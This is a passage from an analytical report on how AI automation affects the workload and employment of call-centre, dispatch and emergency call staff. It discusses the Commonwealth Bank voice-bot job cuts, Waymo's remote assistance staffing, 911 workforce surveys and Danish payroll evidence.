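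This is augmentation in the sense used here. Unlike call diversion, in which a bot takes the simple calls and leaves beginners with the hard ones, the assistant left agents with the same kinds of chats and helped beginners with those they found difficult. Agents seem to have learned from the assistant, because during outages they were still faster than they had been before they got it. Bainbridge's argument would lead one to expect their skills to decline, but these agents were still conducting the conversations themselves, which kept them in practice.

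The job also seems to have become more pleasant. Customers were more polite and asked for a manager less often. Fewer of the newer agents quit, but the evidence for this is weaker than for the other findings. An agent can quit only once, so the researchers couldn't compare the same person's quit rate before and after getting the assistant, and managers may have given it to people they expected to stay. Handling more chats at once could also be tiring, which a count of resolved issues wouldn't measure.

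The study includes only people who had the job, so it can't show whether the company later hired fewer agents. If the number of customers' problems stayed the same, agents who resolved 15% more per hour could do all the work in 13% fewer staff hours. In a call centre with turnover of 50% a year, management could make that cut in about three months by not replacing agents who left. The company could therefore have offered fewer jobs even if the job improved for every agent in the study. Alternatively, cheaper, faster support could have attracted enough new customers to keep everyone employed. Brynjolfsson and colleagues don't claim to know which happened. They also note that the best agents got no extra pay for the use of their chats to train the assistant.

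### Forty-five jobs at the Commonwealth Bank

In July 2025 the Commonwealth Bank of Australia announced that it would cut 45 customer service jobs after introducing a voice bot to answer telephone calls. The bank told staff that the bot had reduced calls by 2,000 a week. It later had to reverse the decision to cut the jobs.

The Finance Sector Union said instead that the number of calls was rising, and that the bank was offering overtime and having team leaders answer the phones. The union took the dispute to the Fair Work Commission, Australia's workplace tribunal. In August the bank dropped the cuts and apologised. It said its initial assessment "did not adequately consider all relevant business considerations", and it let the 45 people choose between keeping their jobs, moving to other roles and leaving.

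The two accounts of the calls could both be true. A bot can handle 2,000 calls a week while other calls increase by more than that. A bank that counts the bot's calls will then see a saving, even though its staff face a longer queue.

Even the bank's own figure of 2,000 calls was too small to justify the cut. If the jobs were full time, at 38 hours a week, 45 people would work 1,710 paid hours, or 51 minutes for each call. If a fifth of paid time went to leave and training, and staff were busy for 85% of the rest, each call would still have to take 35 minutes to account for all 45 jobs. If calls took six minutes, which seems more likely, about eight people could handle all 2,000.

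A centre can keep waiting times down for a while by having team leaders answer calls, but they aren't supervising or training anyone while they do, which can cause problems later. The overtime was a more visible sign of strain. The 45 employees also had an advantage because the bank had named their jobs and given a reason that their union could challenge. If the bank had instead shrunk its workforce slowly by not replacing people who left, there would have been no announcement to reverse.

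### Waymo's remote staff

In a February 2026 letter answering questions from US Senator Edward Markey, Waymo said it had about 70 remote assistance workers on duty at any time for about 3,000 driverless cars, or one worker for every 43 cars. About half of the workers were in the Philippines. Keeping 70 posts filled around the clock takes about 370 employees, based on the earlier staffing calculation.

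When a car's software has low confidence about something, such as whether a lane is closed, it sends these workers a question along with the car's camera views. The worker answers or suggests a path but doesn't steer, and the software determines how to use the advice. A separate team in the United States deals with crashes and with the police.

Driverless cars plainly replace taxi drivers, since a conventional fleet needs a driver in every car on the road. The load on the remote workers is harder to judge. By the fan-out formula, 43 cars would keep one person constantly busy if each needed 84 seconds of help an hour. The real figure must be lower, because some cars are parked or charging and no service can run with its staff fully busy. Waymo also has far fewer cars per person than the nearly 4,800 that Goodall's assumptions would allow. Either its cars need help much more often than Goodall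 assumes, or the company keeps a large margin for busy moments.

The margin was too small on December 20, 2025, when the power cut in San Francisco produced the backlog of requests described earlier. If one in ten of the 7,000 dark-signal crossings that day led to a request, and the 700 requests took two minutes each and all came within 20 minutes, they would have added up to 1,400 minutes of work. The worldwide team of 70 people has exactly that much working time in 20 minutes, so all of them would have had to work on San Francisco without a pause, leaving nobody for cars in other cities.

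Waymo said its main remedy would be a software change that gives the cars information about regional power cuts, so that they can cross dark traffic lights more decisively and send fewer confirmation requests. The number of people Waymo needs therefore depends on how well its engineers anticipate events that stop many cars at once.

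## What workers report and what payroll data show

Companies rarely publish information about how their staff experience automation. Surveys gather this information directly from staff. Payroll records cover every employee, including those who never answer surveys, but contain little beyond pay, hours and job titles. Emergency call-takers have answered many surveys, but most were run with companies that sell software to the call-takers' employers.

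### Emergency call staff

Carey (2026), in *Survey*, reports that 42% of 911 centres were using, piloting or evaluating AI, based on a December 2026 survey of 740 emergency communications professionals. SecurityInfoWatch's *Survey Finds Two-Thirds of 911 Centers Are Using or Exploring AI* (2026) attributes what looks like the same survey to APCO International, a professional association, and RapidSOS, a technology supplier. The articles appeared within a day of each other and list the same three priorities for AI. If it is the same survey, the two-thirds figure presumably includes centres that are "exploring" AI but haven't started to evaluate it.

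Even the lower figure includes both centres whose bots already answer calls and centres that have only seen a sales demonstration. The 740 respondents are individuals, and several may work in the same centre.

Respondents wanted AI to start with transcription, translation and non-emergency calls. Of these uses, only handling non-emergency calls takes whole calls away from staff. Respondents also broadly agreed that AI will never replace human public safety workers. They may well be right that there will always be call-takers, but centres could still employ fewer of them by leaving vacancies unfilled.

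NENA, another professional association, ran a larger survey in 2025, Pulse of 9-1-1, with Carbyne, which sells call-handling systems. It had 1,379 respondents. EMS1 reports that 79% of centres used the same staff for emergency and non-emergency calls, and that only 4% screened non-emergency calls automatically. In most centres, then, diverting a non-emergency call frees someone who also answers emergencies. Where a separate team takes non-emergency calls, emergency staff get no relief unless managers reassign people to emergency calls.

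Asked which AI tools would ease their workload most, 55% of the 2025 respondents chose translation, 49% triage and 41% transcription, according to Built In's *What the Future of Human-AI Collaboration Looks Like for Emergency Response* (2025). Translation is an interesting first choice, because it would speed up some of the slowest calls and leave the easy ones with staff. (That survey also produced a figure of 42%, for centres that were interested in AI but not yet using it. It has nothing to do with the 42% in 2026.)

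National data on staff shortages are poor. In the 2023 edition of the same survey, which had 841 responses, 82% of centres were understaffed, according to the U.S. Fire Administration's *New Survey of Emergency Communications Center Personnel Offers Insight* (2023). In 2026, nearly 60% of 1,975 public safety workers reported shortages, according to PowerDMS's *New report finds public safety agencies are adopting AI*. The lower figure doesn't show that staffing improved, because the later survey also covered police, prisons, fire and ambulance services. "Understaffed" is also vague, since a centre can fill every post its county funds and still fall short of its own staffing target, as Onondaga did by 17 people.

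The best national figure on overtime is still from O*NET, where about half of emergency call-takers reported typically working more than 40 hours a week. A national figure can hide severe overtime at a small centre. One centre in New York State logged 311 overtime hours in the first two weeks of October 2026, about the hours of four full-time employees, and had begun scheduling 16-hour double shifts, according to *Cayuga County 911 dispatchers face double shifts as another employee resigns* (2026).

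NENA's *Third Annual "Pulse of 9-1-1" Report Now Available* (2025) reports that burnout overtook staff shortages as the top concern in the 2025 survey. The change in ranking could mean that burnout got worse, shortages eased, or both. It can't show whether people burn out less in centres that use AI, which a county would want to know before buying a bot. APCO International's *Participate in a National Study of Public Safety Telecommunicator Health and Wellness* invites call-takers to join a study of stress, sleep and burnout, which would provide a baseline.

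### What Danish workers did with the time

*Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) checks what workers in Denmark say against what employers pay them. In late 2024, the national statistics office invited 115,000 workers to take a survey about AI chatbots, and about 25,000 at 7,000 workplaces responded. They worked in 11 occupations that are highly exposed to chatbots, meaning that chatbots could save time on some of their tasks. These occupations included customer support specialists and office clerks, but not dispatchers.

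The researchers linked the answers to monthly tax records of each person's earnings, hours and occupation. They then compared how these changed after ChatGPT launched in November 2022 for chatbot users and for similar non-users. They made the same comparison between workplaces that encouraged chatbots and those that didn't.

Workers used chatbots much more when their employers encouraged it and provided tools and training. Where employers did none of these, about 40% of workers had tried a chatbot at work and 7% used one daily. Where employers did all three, 93% had tried one, 28% used one daily, and 19% reported saving more than an hour a day. The average saving was much smaller. An earlier version of the paper, *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025), put it at 3%, or a little over an hour in a 37-hour week.

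Most users (85%) said they put the saved time into other tasks, some of them new. About 17% of users had taken on tasks created by chatbots where employers promoted their use, compared with about 8% where employers did nothing to promote it. The new work included drafting material, checking what the AI produced and writing rules for its use. Some people who had never used a chatbot also reported new tasks, presumably because their colleagues' drafts still needed checking.

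In the tax records, the estimated effects on earnings and recorded hours were close to zero, and the data rule out an average effect of more than 2% on either. Users can't have taken all their saved time as shorter hours, since that would have cut recorded hours by 3%. The result was the same for daily users and for people who reported large productivity gains.

Chatbot users were somewhat more likely to have changed occupation, often moving into IT support or clerical work. The earnings of those who moved grew 12 percentage points faster than those of other employed workers, but too few people moved to raise average earnings. Using chatbots might help a dispatcher who wants a different job, though people who try new tools may also be more willing to change jobs anyway.

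The Danish results are persuasive about what happened up to December 2024, when the data end. Chatbots in that period mostly helped workers do their tasks. An AI agent that books a pickup or answers a call about a towed car removes the task from the worker's day, and a study of chatbot users offers little evidence about that. The paper's measure of hours also doesn't capture how intense the work is. If the FAA raised controllers' time on position from four hours to five, the recorded length of their shifts would not change.

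### Longer days and busier ones

Other surveys find modest time savings. *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time* (2026) estimates that people who had used generative AI in the previous week spent 3.8% less time working because of it. Averaged over all workers, including non-users, the reduction was 1.4%, or about 34 minutes in a 40-hour week. About half of the users saved almost nothing, while a small group saved more than 20%. A few needed more time, probably because they were learning the tool or fitting it into existing routines.

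That survey counts active hours at work, so someone who finishes early and waits for the end of the day would report time saved that would not appear in payroll records.

Several studies find that people are working more. In *AI and the Extended Workday*, Jiang and colleagues (2025) compared Americans' time diaries with measures of how exposed their occupations were to AI. People in more exposed occupations worked longer hours and had less leisure. The link was stronger where AI made it easier to monitor workers and where workers had little power to bargain over the gains. Both conditions apply in many commercial call centres.

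Exposure measures only what AI could do in an occupation, so a study based on it can't show that the people working longer were using AI. Ranganathan and Ye (2026) observed AI use in an eight-month field study of an American technology company with about 200 employees. Employees worked faster, took on a wider range of tasks and let work spread into more of the day, often without being asked to. One small firm is weak evidence about other workplaces, but the study shows how workers can truthfully report that AI saves time and still end up with more to do.

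*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) reports a similar pattern among software developers at one company, based on the times at which they submitted code, saved changes and reviewed colleagues' work. After they adopted AI, the number of changes they submitted for review rose by about 36%. They were active on about one more day a month, and the time between their first and last recorded action of the day grew by about 40 minutes. The share of activity outside each developer's usual hours rose from 7% to 11%.

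These figures exaggerate the extra hours, as the paper acknowledges, because a developer who submits more changes leaves more timestamps even in a working day of the same length. Most of the increase in output came from more changes per active day. When the researchers controlled for factors that affected all developers in a given month, the increase shrank to about 15%, half of it from extra active days. So the developers probably worked somewhat longer, but by less than 40 minutes a day.

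Average hours can also rise even when nobody works longer. *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes* (2025) compares US occupations whose exposure to AI rose by different amounts over three years. Where exposure rose more, the average week grew by about 12 minutes relative to occupations with similar workforces. The paper attributes this to changes in who held the jobs and in the mix of part-time and full-time posts. Similarly, if a dispatch office stopped replacing part-timers who left, its average week would lengthen even if the remaining staff worked the same hours as before.

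The same paper finds no significant change in employment or unemployment. *The (Short-Term) Effects of Large Language Models on Unemployment and Earnings* (2025) cites what seems to be an earlier version, by Dominski and Lee, which linked rising exposure to lower employment, higher unemployment and shorter hours. If so, the direction of the result depended on the method, and neither version can reliably predict what will happen to dispatchers.

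### Young workers in exposed jobs

The most worrying employment figures are for people at the start of their careers. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) studied payroll records from ADP, a large US payroll company. *The (Short-Term) Effects of Large Language Models on Unemployment and Earnings* reports their finding that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI fell by around 6% between late 2022 and mid-2025. Employment of older workers in the same occupations rose. The declines were in occupations where people use AI to do tasks for them, not where they use it for help with tasks. Pay hardly changed.

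Employers could have caused this decline without dismissing anyone. Workers stay in the 22 to 25 age group for at most four years. If they all start work at 22, about five eighths of the group in mid-2025 had started since late 2022. Hiring just under 10% fewer new starters over that period would then shrink the group by 6%. AT&T's dial telephones affected young women in much the same way, mostly by removing jobs they would otherwise have entered.

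The main argument against blaming AI comes from Denmark, where Humlum and Vestergaard found the same decline in early-career employment in exposed occupations but could also see which employers had adopted chatbots. Jobs for young workers fell no faster at workplaces that encouraged chatbots than at those that didn't. Hiring, departures and total employment didn't differ either, even where employers also paid for tools and training. This suggests the decline has some other cause, such as a general slowdown in hiring for office jobs.

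The objection is strong, but it has gaps. A broker that adopts AI may keep its staff by taking freight from rivals that don't, and comparing them would then make AI appear to protect jobs. Employers may also hire fewer beginners because they expect AI to do the work soon, whether or not they have bought any. And a workplace that encourages its clerks to use a chatbot may not have automated any of the work it would have hired a beginner to do.

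*The (Short-Term) Effects of Large Language Models on Unemployment and Earnings* finds higher earnings in exposed occupations and little or no effect on unemployment. These findings are compatible with a fall in hiring. A young person who doesn't get a job as a dispatcher may stay in education or take a warehouse job, and wouldn't be counted as an unemployed dispatcher in either case. Average earnings in an occupation can also rise because fewer beginners join it. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) concludes that effects may look minimal in survey-based studies while detailed administrative data contain early signs of disruption for entry-level workers.

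### Call centres

Commercial call centre work is closer to dispatch than most of these occupations are, and employment in call centres has started to fall. In *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking*, the workforce data firm Revelio Labs (2026) puts global employment 5.3% below its December 2023 peak. The decline began in rich countries.

In the Philippines, however, the industry association says that contact centres and business process firms added about 60,000 workers in 2025 (*AI was supposed to kill this industry*, The Straits Times, 2026). Both figures can be right, because companies in rich countries may be moving calls to the Philippines while AI reduces the total, and the association's count includes firms that do other kinds of office work. The association also has a reason to advertise growth. If employers are moving work abroad, an American or British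 agent may lose a job to a worker in Manila in the same year that the employer buys a bot, and a count of jobs in one country will make automation appear to eliminate more jobs than it does.

A 5.3% fall in not quite three years is small for an industry with so much turnover. If half the staff leave each year, as in many of the centres Gans and colleagues described, employers could produce the whole fall by not replacing about one leaver in 25. Workers there would probably not notice, because most of their colleagues change every year or two anyway.

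### Why staff and payrolls can disagree

Survey answers can miss job losses. In a hypothetical dispatch office, 20 people work eight-hour shifts and share 120 hours of work a day. New software cuts that work by 5%, to 114 hours.

| What happens next | Staff | Hours per shift | Load per worker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone stays | 20 | 8 | 0.71 |
| Everyone stays, and checking the software takes 6 hours a day | 20 | 8 | 0.75 |
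| One person leaves and is not replaced | 19 | 8 | 0.75 |
| Three people leave and are not replaced | 17 | 8 | 0.84 |

In every row, the remaining staff can truthfully report in a survey that the software saves them 5% of their time on the old tasks and that nobody has been dismissed. Their pay and hours stay the same, so a payroll study that follows them will find no effect. The survey doesn't reach the three people who left or anyone who might have been hired to replace them. A study of headcount would detect the missing jobs but couldn't distinguish the first row from the second, even though the software gives staff some relief in one and none in the other.

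Surveys can also overstate the time saved. People are bad at estimating how long a task would have taken without the software, and someone who likes a tool may give it too much credit. The Danish workers may have saved less time than they thought, in which case there was less of an effect to find in the payroll records.

A useful study of a dispatch office would therefore combine its payroll records and call logs with interviews of former employees. This would cost little compared with most of the research described here, because the employer already has the records.

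### From the office to the shift

Much of this evidence comes from people who can decide when to work and, to some extent, how much. A developer with a faster tool can submit more code and can work in the evening, while a call-taker works fixed shifts and handles only the emergencies that come in. The small interview study *AI in the Workplace* (2026) found this difference in workers' expectations. Five IT workers thought AI would reduce their hours. Six service workers expected no change, because the arrival of customers doesn't depend on AI. Three healthcare workers expected less strenuous work but the same hours, since they would still be responsible for patients.

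These were predictions, and two other service workers made gloomier ones. One expected shorter hours and lower pay, and the other expected longer hours dealing with the AI's mistakes.

Time saved is also harder to use on a shift. In the invented call centre, where calls average 3.6 minutes without the AI, a 3% saving is six to seven seconds a call. Each of the nine call-takers saves nearly ten minutes over eight hours, but only a few seconds at a time between calls, which is too short for training and of little use for anything else. The Danish finding that people put saved time into other tasks probably applies less to them than to dispatchers who plan routes or build rosters, who can accumulate a quarter of an hour and use it for another task.

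The findings on longer days apply better to freight than to emergency calls. A broker can handle more shipments per person whenever its software gets faster, as C.H. Robinson has done. In an emergency centre with fixed cover, workloads rise when fewer people answer the same calls or when staff work extra shifts.

Payroll data records extra shifts, which makes it more useful in a dispatch centre than in an office. If one of 20 call-takers leaves and the centre keeps every post on the roster filled, the other 19 cover the gap, and their average week grows from 40 hours to about 42. When someone leaves an office, recorded hours may not change, because colleagues absorb the work or drop it. But if the centre instead removes a post from the roster, the overtime disappears and each remaining shift gets busier. The payroll data then suggests that conditions have improved, and only the call logs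 can show that the work got harder.
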